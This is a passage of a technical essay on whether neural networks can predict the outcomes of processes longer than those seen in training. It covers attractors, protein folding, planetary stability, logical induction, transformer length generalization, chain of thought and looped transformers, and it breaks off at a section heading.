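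A proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about which polynomials have small arithmetic circuits, followed a week later. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the field's most important result of the year so far, but adds that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. He explained in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that proving P ≠ NP is hard because it requires showing that every efficient algorithm, including a neural network with any possible setting of its weights, fails on some problem.

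Even if the conjecture is true, a deep transformer could in principle compose 880,000 rearrangements from S₅ in one pass, because twenty rounds of merging would fit into a hundred layers. Real models fall far short of this. One that Lee tested without visible reasoning got 3 of 100 two-step cases right, but Lee warns that the theory doesn't explain errors on short inputs.

The limit is much more serious for processes like Rule 110. If they have no parallel shortcut, the number of layers needed grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the number of steps, and perhaps in proportion to the number of steps. With proportional growth, a hundred layers might cover a few hundred steps. To go further, the model would have to write out intermediate states or reuse its layers.

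We don't know whether the endpoint of a long period of human thought can be found without following the process. Merging steps works for S₅ because the combined effect of many steps is always as easy to write down as the effect of one. The effect of an hour's thought depends on everything the thinker remembers and believes, and we know of no compact way to write down how even two hours of thought, let alone 880,000, would change every possible thinker.

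### Processes that settle

The rule x/2 + 3 has an even better shortcut than repeated squaring. Its value approaches 6 from any start, so solving x = x/2 + 3 gives the endpoint without running any steps. The value 6 is an *attractor*, a state or set of states toward which a process moves from many starting points. When a process has an attractor, its endpoint can be easier to predict than its path. For example, how fast coffee cools depends on the cup, the draught and the amount of coffee, but it ends at room temperature.

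The endpoint is harder to predict when a process has several attractors. A pendulum with an iron bob that swings over three magnets comes to rest near one of them. The possible endpoints are easy to list, but from many release points a tiny push changes which magnet the bob stops near, and predicting which one can take as much work as following the swing. Other processes never stop moving but stay within a set of typical states. For these, only averages may be predictable, as with climate.

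A process that settles doesn't necessarily have a shortcut, either. A program that prints its answer and stops has settled, yet the argument about the self-defeating predictor still applies to it. Prediction is easier when many different starts and paths lead to the same endpoint. For example, a predictor could ignore most of the century if people who began with opposite views and read the same books in different orders would all reach the same conclusion, but not if the conclusion depended on the order of reading.

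Attractors also affect rollouts, in a way that is easy to confuse with this. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) studies Rule 30, a cellular automaton with no known shortcut, which the networks had to follow step by step. Each network applied the same block of layers once per step of the automaton and trained on 1 to 12 steps, with only the final row as the label. Networks that carried their internal state forward unchanged became unreliable somewhere between steps 18 and 31. Adding a fixed decay, which kept 90% of the old state at each step before adding the block's update, made every trained copy almost perfect at 60 steps, five times the training horizon.

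The decay worked because it made small errors in the network's internal numbers die out without making the automaton settle. A network whose state came to rest would have failed, since every step has to produce a new row. Kavuncu and Hafez describe the requirement as contraction toward the set of valid states rather than toward a single point.

This protection does not undo a disturbance large enough to flip cells. After one, the networks with decay usually went back to applying Rule 30 correctly, but they applied it to the wrong row and never returned to the true one. A long forecast could fail in the same way if a simulated thinker made one bad inference in the third year and then reasoned without further error to a conclusion that the real person would not have reached.

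### Learning from recorded endpoints

If enough processes of the right length have already finished, a model can learn from records of them how the start relates to the end. It doesn't need the algebra of the process or even a correct account of its steps.

Protein structure is the best-known example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, often within milliseconds or seconds. A simulation of the atoms advances about two femtoseconds per step, so one millisecond takes around 500 billion steps. AlphaFold 2, described in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), predicts the folded shape from the chain's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, without simulating the folding. It was trained on structures that experimenters had measured over decades. In a blind test in 2020, its median backbone error was 0.96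 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold seems to have learned little about how proteins fold. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current Structure Predictors Are Not Learning the Physics of Protein Folding*, compared the intermediate shapes produced by AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs with experimental evidence on folding. The programs predicted folding pathways worse than a trivial classifier based on features such as chain length. So a model can predict endpoints very well even if it predicts the process poorly, which is fine as long as the new endpoints resemble known ones.

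Following the steps can still be the better method when people have recorded the steps as well as the endpoints. To find how strongly a molecule binds to a catalyst's surface, chemists guess where the atoms sit, calculate the forces on them with quantum mechanics, move them a little, and repeat until the forces almost vanish. This process is called *relaxation*. The Open Catalyst 2020 dataset contains about 1.3 million relaxations with some 265 million steps in total, or about 200 steps each.

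A network can predict the final energy directly from the starting positions, or it can learn the forces and carry out the relaxation itself. *Equiformer* (Liao and Smidt, 2022) predicted the energy directly, with an average error of about 0.47 electronvolts. Its successor *EquiformerV2* (Liao, Wood and colleagues, 2023) carried out the relaxation, with an error of about 0.31. The improvement can't be credited to the method alone, because the second network was larger and more advanced. It also learned from more than a hundred million intermediate structures, while the first learned from about 460,000 relaxations. But the extra data is partly a benefit of the method, since every step of a relaxation is a training example. Small errors along the way also tend to shrink, because the atoms are moving toward a low-energy arrangement. Carrying out the relaxation requires one forward pass per step,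 while direct prediction requires only one in total.

Predictions about planetary systems look most like a real leap in time. Planets on tightly packed orbits can circle their star for a very long time and then collide or scatter. *Predicting the Long-Term Stability of Compact Multiplanet Systems* (Tamayo, Cranmer and colleagues, 2020) presents SPOCK, a classifier that predicts whether a system will remain stable for a billion orbits. It simulates only the first ten thousand orbits, measures features such as how chaotic the motion is, and passes them to a set of decision trees. This is up to 100,000 times faster than a full simulation.

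The researchers trained SPOCK on about 100,000 three-planet systems that they had simulated for up to the full billion orbits, so its training horizon is a billion orbits and its extrapolation factor is one. SPOCK did generalize to systems with five planets, but this changed the kind of system, not the length of time. It therefore doesn't show that forecasting from a week of thinking to a century of it is feasible, even though a century is only about 5,200 times as long as a week.

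Even a billion orbits is short compared with the age of many real systems. A planet with a ten-day year completes that many in 27 million years, and many known systems are billions of years old. A system that SPOCK correctly labels stable could still break up at two billion orbits, and no label in SPOCK's training data would have shown this.

SPOCK is still encouraging in one respect, because the first hundred-thousandth of the often chaotic motion it predicts contains enough information for a useful forecast of a yes-or-no endpoint. The first week of someone's reflection might be just as informative about where they would end up. But the researchers learned which early signs mattered by studying systems whose fate they knew, and nobody can do that for a century of reflection.

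### Forecasting computations too long to run

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal account of how to learn about computations before anyone can run them. A *logical inductor* is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "this program eventually prints 1", and revises them every day while a theorem prover works through proofs and slowly reveals which statements are true.

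The definition treats each probability as a price. At a price of 0.30, a trader can pay 30 cents for a share worth a dollar if the statement is true. A trader is any trading strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. The procedure is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm can achieve this by simulating more and more traders and setting prices at which none of them can keep winning.

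If someone can easily generate an endless list of programs that all eventually print 1 and stop, the probability that the inductor gives on day n to the nth program printing 1 approaches 1 as n grows, even if that program runs for far longer than n days. If the probability stayed at 0.9, a trader could keep buying shares at 90 cents and later collect a dollar for each. In this way, the inductor eventually learns any such pattern that a polynomial-time trader could exploit. When there is no usable pattern, as seems to be the case for very distant digits of π, the probability of each possible digit approaches one in ten.

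None of these results gives a date by which the forecasts become good. The definition rules out only unlimited profits, so it allows losses of any finite size. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices in any way on a finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A procedure that produces nonsense for the first trillion days can therefore satisfy the definition.

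No general formula can give the time it takes for the inductor's probability for a statement to get close to its final value. The probabilities approach 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. If we could compute that time, we could wait that long and then mechanically separate the provable statements from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no mechanical test can do this for ordinary arithmetic.

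A logical inductor could forecast a century of reflection only if someone had written the reflection as a program. Even then, its forecast on any particular day could be badly wrong.

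## Transformers trained on short problems and tested on longer ones

Some processes have a short rule that gives the endpoint at any length, but a model trained on short cases may not learn it. Researchers have studied this most on addition, copying and *parity*, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Ordinary transformers usually fail on these tasks when the input is a little longer than the longest training example. *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) cites an earlier case in which a small transformer learned to add seven-digit numbers perfectly, with worked steps, but got 0% of eight-digit sums right.

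### Why longer problems break them

Attention on its own barely distinguishes the order of tokens, so designers add a *position encoding*, which marks each token's place in the text. The simplest kind gives every place its own learned set of numbers. Training on texts of 20 tokens leaves the numbers for place 21 at their random starting values.

Other encodings use the distance between two tokens, but the distances that matter also grow with the length of the problem. If a problem gives two sixteen-digit numbers with a plus sign between them, each digit of the second number is 17 tokens after the matching digit in the first. With 32-digit numbers the gap is 33 tokens, which is longer than any gap between matching digits in training. Copying has the same difficulty, because the gap between each output token and its original is as long as the text.

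Attention also spreads more thinly over a longer text. It gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the one relevant token scores 6 points above all the others, which tie. It gets 96% of the weight among 20 tokens, 67% among 200 and 17% among 2,000. A network that puts nearly all its weight on the right digit in a short problem therefore puts most of it on irrelevant tokens in a long one. This affects a majority vote less, because the vote needs an average over all the tokens.

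A network may learn a separate method for each length. To test for this, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the number of examples one model needed to learn remainder sums of many lengths at once with the total needed by separate models that each learned one length. A model that reused a single step would need far fewer examples than the separate models combined. In the worst case, a transformer writing a chain of thought needed about 3.6 times as many as the separate models combined.

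Recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, did share what they learned across lengths, at least when they gave either each running remainder as they read or only the final answer. The same models that shared what they learned across lengths also extrapolated to longer problems, and the others did not.

More training can make transformers worse at handling texts longer than those they were trained on. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained transformers with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, performance peaked later, at 44,000 steps, and at a higher level, but the score on a set of long-text tasks still fell to almost half its maximum by the end of training.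 These results count against the hope that a general push toward simplicity, such as weight decay, will produce rules that hold at every length.

Transformers also fail at parity because they don't learn the rule even on short strings, so they have none to extrapolate. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on 65,536 examples of strings with only eight symbols. The networks got just 50% to 59% right when tested on a sample of those same examples. Changing any one symbol changes the answer, and earlier theory suggests that this isolates the correct weight settings, leaving training little to guide it toward them.

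### Predicting which tasks will extrapolate

In 2022 Anil and colleagues tested transformers on parity and on working out a variable's final value in a block of code. Other early studies tried arithmetic, sorting and copying. According to the summary of this work in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, transformers extrapolated to longer problems on some tasks but failed on most, and changing the format or the position encoding fixed some of the failures.

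In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed an explanation, the *RASP-L conjecture*, which says that a transformer will length-generalize on a task if and only if a short RASP-L program solves it. RASP-L is a small programming language whose commands stand for operations that a transformer can carry out easily. C-RASP, the counting language described earlier, followed in 2024 and made the idea precise enough for proofs. It can express a majority vote but not parity, because comparing counts does not give the remainder after division by two. Huang and colleagues then proved that an ideal learner of the kind described earlier, choosing among transformers, eventually length-generalizes on tasks that have suitable C-RASP programs.

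Altabaa and colleagues tested C-RASP and six other theories against real training runs. They trained networks on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task, they combined three network sizes with nine position encodings and trained each of the 27 designs from five random starts, giving 135 networks. They counted a task as solved if at least one network stayed above 90% at every tested size, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

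Transformers generalized to longer inputs on majority voting but not on parity or binary addition. C-RASP predicted 13 of 16 outcomes correctly, more than any other theory, but predicting failure every time would have been right on 10. One of its three errors was on a task that transformers solved, finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and reporting what came after it. Attention can look up a symbol by its content, but C-RASP has no such operation. The other two errors were on bracket tasks with shallow nesting, where a suitable C-RASP program exists but the transformers didn't extrapolate.

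No position encoding worked on every task. Only one of the 135 networks succeeded on brackets of a single type with unlimited nesting, and identifying it required having the answers at size 256.

### What the successful models were given

Since 2025 researchers have reported several large improvements. Most of them depended on something the designers knew about long problems.

One method is to include a longer related task in the training. *Extrapolation by Association* trained networks on addition up to 16 digits and on related tasks up to 32. Two of the related tasks were adding each column without carrying and marking where the carries occur, so the networks had practised the parts of addition at the lengths later used to test addition itself. Networks trained on addition alone did not extrapolate to longer sums.

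Long inputs alone were not enough, since training networks to copy the first number from inputs formatted like addition problems did not help. For text, training networks to find what follows a repeated snippet helped them copy longer strings, but training them to reverse strings did not.

The transfer worked best when the related task was no more than twice as long as the main one. To apply this method to deliberation, developers would need a related kind of thinking for which people had already recorded the outcomes of longer runs. If the same ratio held, one such task would extend predictions from one week of deliberation to two.

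Ordinary text may also give a model practice that helps it with longer problems. The same researchers trained versions of a small language model, saved at different points in its original training, on addition and maze-solving. Versions that had been trained on more text extrapolated further on both tasks, although the model could not do this kind of addition beforehand and the maze symbols had not appeared in its original training.

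A second method is to show the network which tokens correspond. With *index hints*, designers put the same marker on matching digits, so the network can match markers instead of measuring a distance. In a related method, matching digits share a position label. Lee's comparison of earlier work reports that this method reached about 95% accuracy on addition at five times the training length. The comparison also includes a transformer that was trained on texts of 50 tokens and copied texts of 1,000 with 95% accuracy. That model found the last few tokens it had copied in the original text and then copied what came next, so it failed when the same few tokens appeared twice.

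Lee's own method, PRISM, uses no such markers. The network keeps a probability distribution over positions and learns when to move it forward, move it back or reset it. PRISM extended step-by-step addition and multiplication from 10 digits to more than 30, and some copying tasks to 15 times the training length. This is one of the cleanest successes because nothing in the training described longer problems, although the arithmetic training did include every intermediate step.

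In a third method, designers write out the whole procedure. *The Imitation Game* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model, on worked solutions that imitate a *Turing machine*, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. The Python programs that generated the solutions unrolled every loop into a plain sequence, kept each step very small, and copied the values needed for a step to the start of that step. The copying helps with the distance problem because it keeps the values to be combined close together.

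When adding large numbers, the model scored 97.0% on problems in the short range used for training, 92.5% in a medium range and 86.5% in a long one. In the long range, accuracy was 24% with index hints and 35% with the digits written in reverse order. On other tasks, the method worked on sequences five to ten times as long as those in training, though accuracy declined somewhat. All three features of the method contributed to its performance. On a scheduling-style problem that a greedy algorithm solves, accuracy in the long range was 62% with all three, 31% without the copied values and 11% without the unrolled loops.

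The programs that wrote these solutions already contained the algorithm, and the model learned to carry it out for more steps. But nobody has a program that produces the correct next thought of a person deciding a moral question.

### An external memory and a short list of cases

The largest increases in length from training to testing come from Malach and colleagues, whose networks added thousand-digit numbers after training on five digits. Their best model, Mamba, is a *state-space model*, a relative of the recurrent network that also has a fixed-size memory. They prove that any such model must fail on tasks where the number of possible answers keeps growing with length, even if it can write unlimited intermediate steps. A fixed-size memory has a finite number of states, so it can produce only a finite number of different answers.

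An external memory removes this limit if the model can keep going back to it while it works. Using it only once, at the start, is not enough. In the arithmetic experiments, the model could place pointers in the text, move them one token at a time and read what was there. Malach and colleagues prove that, given suitable worked examples and a similar tool that can also write, a simple learner can extrapolate to any length on any task a computer can solve. The learner in the proof matches strings against its training data and is not a neural network.

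Addition shows why this can work so well. Each column involves two digits and possibly a carry, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and a modest number of five-digit sums covers them all. If the model always has the right two digits in front of it, the thousandth column contains nothing new, and a rollout that gets each case right can continue indefinitely. The process becomes longer with almost no distribution shift. We know of no comparable list of cases for human thought.

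Results on other tasks varied. The table gives the greatest length at which each model stayed above 5% accuracy, and its accuracy at that length. Mamba may be able to handle longer multiplication problems than the table shows, because the tests stopped at 1,000 digits.

| Task | Longest in training | Mamba | Pythia, a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 20 digits, 79% |
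| Multiply by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 14 digits, 12% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 discs | 12 discs, 49% | 8 discs, 100% |

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Increasing the number of discs from 8 to 12 lengthens the shortest solution from 255 moves to 4,095. Mamba was right about half the time at 16 times its training horizon, measured in moves. But that was the best of ten training runs, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

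The transformers had the same tools and worked examples as Mamba, so these were not enough to make them extrapolate. Malach and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained versions of both models to fix a bug in programs with up to 16 functions. When both learned from the records of a real coding agent, the transformer did better than Mamba on small programs. On programs larger than any in training, Mamba did better if it had learned from agents that repeatedly ran and edited the code.

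### Large pretrained models

Extrapolation is harder to measure in commercial language models because outsiders don't know the longest parity or addition problem in the training data. They can test where accuracy falls, but they can't calculate an extrapolation factor without knowing that length.

Altabaa and colleagues tested five such models, released between 2024 and early 2026, on problems of up to 128 items. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples of size 12. With reasoning switched off, the models did reliably well only when they had to notice a single item, such as a 0 in a string of 1s or a particular link in a list of links. They failed at majority voting on long strings, although small transformers trained only on that task succeeded. So broad pretraining did not give the models a general counting rule they could apply in one pass.

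GPT-5 did much better when it could reason first, and it solved most of the tasks at size 128. The exceptions included binary addition and brackets. Some of the addition failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens, but excluding them would not have changed the overall result. The bracket failures probably reflect an awkward answer format. These models are no longer the newest, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence of the limits of current ones.

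Vasylenko and colleagues achieved a far larger factor with SmolLM3, a pretrained model with three billion weights. They limited how far back attention could reach in some of its layers and trained it further with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Training texts stayed at about 4,000 tokens, but the model could then find a planted fact without error in texts 64 times as long. Finding one fact takes no more reasoning steps in a long text than in a short one, so this is good evidence that better training can reduce the problems with positions and thin attention, but little evidence about processes that need more steps.

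### What written steps buy, and why they fail too

When a model writes out the steps of a problem, each step is small. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that the memory needed to multiply two numbers in one go grows with the square of the number of digits, but stays about the same if the model writes out the steps. In principle, the model can then reuse the same few operations on longer numbers.

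In practice, a longer problem needs a longer chain of thought, so the model has to find its place in a text longer than any it has seen. Given enough written steps, a transformer with the right weights can carry out any computation. But with standard position encodings and a fixed set of symbols, the theory guarantees extrapolation only if every next symbol of the chain follows from a C-RASP program. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that any yes-or-no problem with such a chain is already in TC⁰, the class of problems that a fixed number of counting layers can solve. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, the theory doesn't guarantee extrapolation for chains of this form on tasks like composing rearrangements of five objects.

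Parity shows how much depends on the form of the steps. Kraus and colleagues give a chain in which the model alternates "even", "odd", "even", "odd" until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The input 1101 has three 1s, so the model writes four words and correctly ends on "odd". To choose each word, it only has to look at the previous one and compare two counts, and C-RASP can express both operations. But someone had to design that chain. In a more natural one, where the model reads the input from left to right, it must keep track of its place.

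Most of the difficulty comes from copying arbitrary text and from finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times. For copying, Kraus and colleagues give every memory cell a unique label, called a *signpost*, which the model can use to find the cell. For finding the most recent value, they record changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records every switch between 0 and 1. If the cell has switched from 0 to 1 one more time than from 1 to 0, it now holds 1. The model can work this out by counting the switches, without finding the latest entry.

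With both changes, they prove that an idealized learner can extrapolate on any computation. Long problems need more labels than short ones, so the proof also assumes an unlimited supply of labels and a learner that can compare labels it has never seen. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch on parity, logical formulas and rearrangements did not extrapolate with ordinary written steps, but did better with these formats. The same ideas improved the answers of pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

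Models sometimes do better on longer problems when they answer without first writing out their reasoning. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether statements in logic were true. One version wrote a proof before its verdict, and the other gave only the verdict. They were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length for their type and tested on statements with longer proofs. The models that wrote proofs usually did better on types with a great variety of statements and fairly short proofs, but worse on less varied types. The largest gap was 50 percentage points, for a model with 7 billion weights on the type with the longest proofs.

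Statements of that type are claims that some pigeons, each allowed only in certain holes, cannot all have a hole to themselves. The models that wrote proofs gave fewer wrong verdicts overall, but on long problems they often never reached a verdict. A formal proof of such a statement can be exponentially long, while a matching algorithm can quickly check whether the pigeons fit. A model that predicts the verdict directly can therefore benefit from a shortcut that a model trained to write out the proof will not use. Tong and colleagues did not show that their direct predictors had found this shortcut.

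A model's estimate can also get worse when the model runs for more steps than it was trained on. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami, 2026) analyses models that learn to imitate a limited number of steps of gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate through repeated small corrections. Past the trained number of steps, each step can add a new error or magnify the old ones. When the training contexts were short, training on more steps could at first increase the long-run error, and the process became stable only after training on many more.

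A model may be able to avoid long texts altogether. In *summarized chain of thought*, it works for a while, writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports Sudoku experiments in which the total amount of reasoning differed by orders of magnitude between training and testing, while each segment stayed about as long as in training. The paper calls this much easier than ordinary length generalization, because the model never has to handle a longer text. A Sudoku summary needs little more than the current grid and the guesses still open, so it stays short however long the search takes. The same method would apply to a person's reflection only if everything that mattered to their later thinking could be summarized as briefly after fifty years as after a week.

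## Models that repeat a learned step more often than in training

A *looped model* can compute for longer without generating more text. It repeatedly applies the same block of layers to its *hidden state*, the numbers it keeps for each token, then reads an answer from the final state. In many designs, the state after loop t+1 is h(t+1) = B(h(t) + e), where B is the block and e is the original input, added at every loop so that it isn't lost. This is a rollout inside the network, with B as the step map.

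Developers can change the number of loops after training. A model trained with 20 loops can run 200 loops with the same weights, which gives it ten times the serial depth. If one loop carries out one step of a process, a process ten times as long needs only ten times as many loops.

In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that recurrent networks trained on small problems could solve larger ones by running for more iterations. In 2022 Bansal and colleagues found that running even longer can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which they called *overthinking*. They reduced it by feeding the input back in at every iteration and changing the training.

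*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in looped transformers trained to follow chains of facts. "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" is a chain of two. A model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 facts struggled with longer chains when run for eight loops, but could follow chains of 19 when run for more. The gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the best wrong one rose over successive loops and then fell, and its peak was lower for longer chains. Feeding the input back in didn't solve the problem.

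Looping doesn't guarantee that a model will work on processes longer than those in its training data. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports that when standard looped transformers were trained on expressions nested two levels deep, their accuracy fell toward chance just beyond that depth. A much more restricted design stayed exact.

### What a final answer leaves open

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, show that a model scored only on its final answer in training can lose that answer if it keeps looping. Each prompt gave the rules of a simple machine with four to eight states and a list of up to 32 input symbols. The model had to give the machine's final state and last output, using one loop per symbol. On lists of 32 symbols, it was always right at loop 32, but on the same problems it was right 61% of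 the time at loop 33 and only 22% at loop 64.

The model had learned the step map. The answer for the eighth symbol appeared at loop 8, the answer for the ninth at loop 9, and so on. The researchers then copied the hidden state at the eighth symbol from one problem into another. In all ten models and all 237 pairs where the copy should have changed the outcome, every later answer was the one that followed from the copied state.

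But training had not required the model to keep an answer once it reached one. When the researchers scored one randomly chosen position in each example, instead of always the last, the model had to keep any answer it reached early until the final loop. Accuracy at loop 64 rose to 99.8%. This method requires labels for intermediate states. Training with a random number of extra loops, from zero to eight, needed only final answers and gave 86% accuracy at loop 64, compared with 30% for always adding four.

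Even when a model keeps a correct intermediate answer that researchers can read, its later steps may not be able to use it. Zhou and colleagues froze each position's hidden state as soon as its answer became readable, and final accuracy fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%, even in models that kept their answers well. Freezing the state four loops later didn't reduce accuracy.

### Giving each loop one step to do

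In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose Progress-Aligned Recurrence, a training method that specifies what each loop should achieve. They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with 24 layers. The first eight layers process the prompt once, the middle eight form the loop, and the last eight turn the hidden state into an answer.

Suppose a problem has d operations, and z(k) is the true state after the first k of them. The training loss is the sum, over the scored loops, of

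CE(answer read at loop k, z(min(k, d))).

Cross-entropy (CE) is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Loop 1 must give the state after one operation, loop 2 the state after two, and so on. The default method runs exactly d loops and scores the last eight. Because the problems vary in length, it scores every loop up to the longest training length on some of them.

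The second part of the method controls the size of the hidden state. After each loop, the model rescales every token's state to the size it had after the first loop:

s(k) ← s(k) × rms(s(1)) / rms(s(k)),

where rms is the root mean square, a measure of the typical size of the numbers. If a block made the state just 1% larger at each loop, the state would be 1.4 times its original size after 32 loops, but 163 times after 512. The block would then be working on numbers far larger than any in training.

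The main test was *swap-S₅*, a form of the S₅ problem, which a fixed number of layers probably can't solve at every length. Five boxes hold five items, and each move either swaps two items or does nothing. Training sequences had at most 32 moves. The researchers tested the models on 1,024 sequences of 512 moves, 16 times the training maximum, and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right item in all five boxes. Accuracy averaged 95.5% over six training runs.

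They also trained the same language model to write out the arrangement after every move. Its accuracy was 100% at 32 moves but fell to 36% at 64 and 0.8% at 512, which is what guessing among the 120 arrangements would give. The best earlier looped design, from *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), scored 55.7% at 512 moves. It passes its final state from each token to the next. It has fewer than 30 million weights and no pretraining, so the comparison with a model of half a billion weights isn't equal. When Zhang and colleagues passed the state on only once every four tokens, accuracy at 64 moves fell from 100% to 20%, which shows how much this task depends on updating the state at every move.

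To find out which parts of their method mattered, Wang and colleagues used an easier S₅ test that asks about only one box, so guessing is right 20% of the time. Training used up to 16 moves and the longest tests had 256, so the highest extrapolation factor they could measure was 16. They counted a model as succeeding at a given length if its accuracy was at least 60%. Where the table gives several figures, each comes from a separate training run.

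| What training asks for | State rescaled | Extrapolation factor | Accuracy at 256 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer at every loop | Yes | 2.1, 2.0 | 21%, 21% |
| Final answer at the last loop | No | 1.5 | 15% |
| Final answer at the last loop | Yes | under 4, under 1, 8 | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| State after k moves at loop k | No | 1.8 | 20% |
| State after k moves at loop k | Yes | 16, 16, 16 | 100%, 100%, 99% |

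Neither part works well alone. Training the model to give the final answer at every loop requires the first loop to produce something it hasn't had time to compute, which encourages shortcuts that work only on short problems. Extra computation wasn't a substitute for the method either. A version with 48 separate layers and one trained with a random number of loops both had factors below 2.

Zhou and colleagues' small networks learned an exact step map from final answers, but training on final answers failed here, probably because a pretrained model with 24 layers can handle several moves in one pass. It can therefore fit short problems without learning to do one move per loop. Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation on a related problem. They started from a model that already solved 16 moves in a single pass, and it kept using that shortcut and reached an extrapolation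 factor of only about 1.4.

### Training without intermediate labels

Most real data don't include the true state after every step. Wang and colleagues get around this by treating the first j moves of a problem as a shorter problem with its own answer. They give a copy of the model the prompt cut off after j moves, and train the model so that loop j of its full run matches the copy's answer. The only true labels are final answers. The model learns the shortest problems first, and its answers to them then serve as targets for longer ones.

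The best version of this method got 85% on the one-box test at 256 moves, while no other method trained only on final answers exceeded 36%. On swap-S₅ the method failed at first, apparently because of the position numbers in long prompts, and four models scored between 0% and 5.5% at 512 moves. The researchers then briefly trained these models further while multiplying the position numbers by random factors of up to 8, and the scores rose to 27%, 66%, 99.7% and 99.7%.

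This method might suit records of deliberation, because the first day of a week's thinking is also a day's thinking with its own conclusion. But a swap-S₅ prompt lists all 512 moves, so the model only has to apply them, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a person will read, hear and think of over a century.

The method also needs a process with a definite state after each step. Wang and colleagues tested it on deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, a task where a model can explore many routes at once. Every version had a factor below 3.5. Ordinary text also lacks an agreed sequence of intermediate states. In *ARLoop* (2026), language models trained with at most four loops got no better at predicting text when they ran for more. *UpLoop* (2026) reports a small success with a model that was trained with three loops and improved on all six coding benchmarks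 when it ran a fourth.

### Differences between training runs

Averages hide large differences between runs. In a set of six swap-S₅ runs, five scored at least 99.6% at 512 moves and the sixth scored 59.9%. Larger models were less reliable. On the one-box test at 256 moves, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights averaged 72%, 58% and 81%, although the best run at each size scored 100%.

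In a starker example, *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) reports that all 64 of its looped transformers were perfect on new problems of the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0% to 100%. Four networks that differed only in their random seeds ranged from 10% to 95%. Picking the best run again requires endpoint labels at the longer lengths.

Randomizing the number of loops in training makes accuracy vary less between runs. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, the standard deviation between runs on long additions was 9.9 percentage points when the number of loops always equalled the number of digits. It fell to 5.9 when training varied the number by up to five, and to 2.7 when the model learned a probability distribution over stopping times. Learning the distribution also raised average accuracy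 from 22% to 45%, measured at each model's best loop.

On copying, the learned distribution again reduced the standard deviation across runs, from 13.2 points to 2.7, but average accuracy fell from 69% to 43%. Agreement between independently trained forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they are right about untested lengths.

### Learning when to stop

Progress-Aligned Recurrence produces models that overthink, meaning they lose accuracy when run for too many loops. On 512-move problems, they give the right answer at loop 512, but accuracy falls to nearly zero within a few more loops. This happens because the block has learned to apply the next move, and no moves remain after loop 512.

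Wang and colleagues therefore trained the same output layers to predict whether the work was finished. The target was "No" before the last move and "Yes" once it was done. The model returns its answer from the first loop where "Yes" has a probability above 50% and at least six of the eight loops starting there also pass that mark. This *learned halting* scored 92.9% at 512 moves, compared with 93.2% when the researchers set the number of loops for the same models. Stopping at the first "Yes" scored only 78%, because brief false signals ended some runs too early.

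Another option is to train the model to keep its answer after finishing. When the researchers added loops in which the model had to repeat the final answer, accuracy at 512 moves fell below 1%. A version also trained with stretched position numbers averaged 77%, with large differences between runs. The researchers' explanation is that the same block has to meet two conflicting demands, changing the state at every loop until the last move and then leaving it unchanged.

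In swap-S₅, the prompt shows where the process ends, so the model only has to detect that it has used up the list of moves. In the fact-chain experiments, Kohli and colleagues tried a more general rule, which stopped the model when its answer barely changed from one loop to the next. This rule often stopped the model too soon, because the answer could change very little even when the model was very uncertain. Stopping only when the model was also confident gave better results.

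### Too few loops and too many

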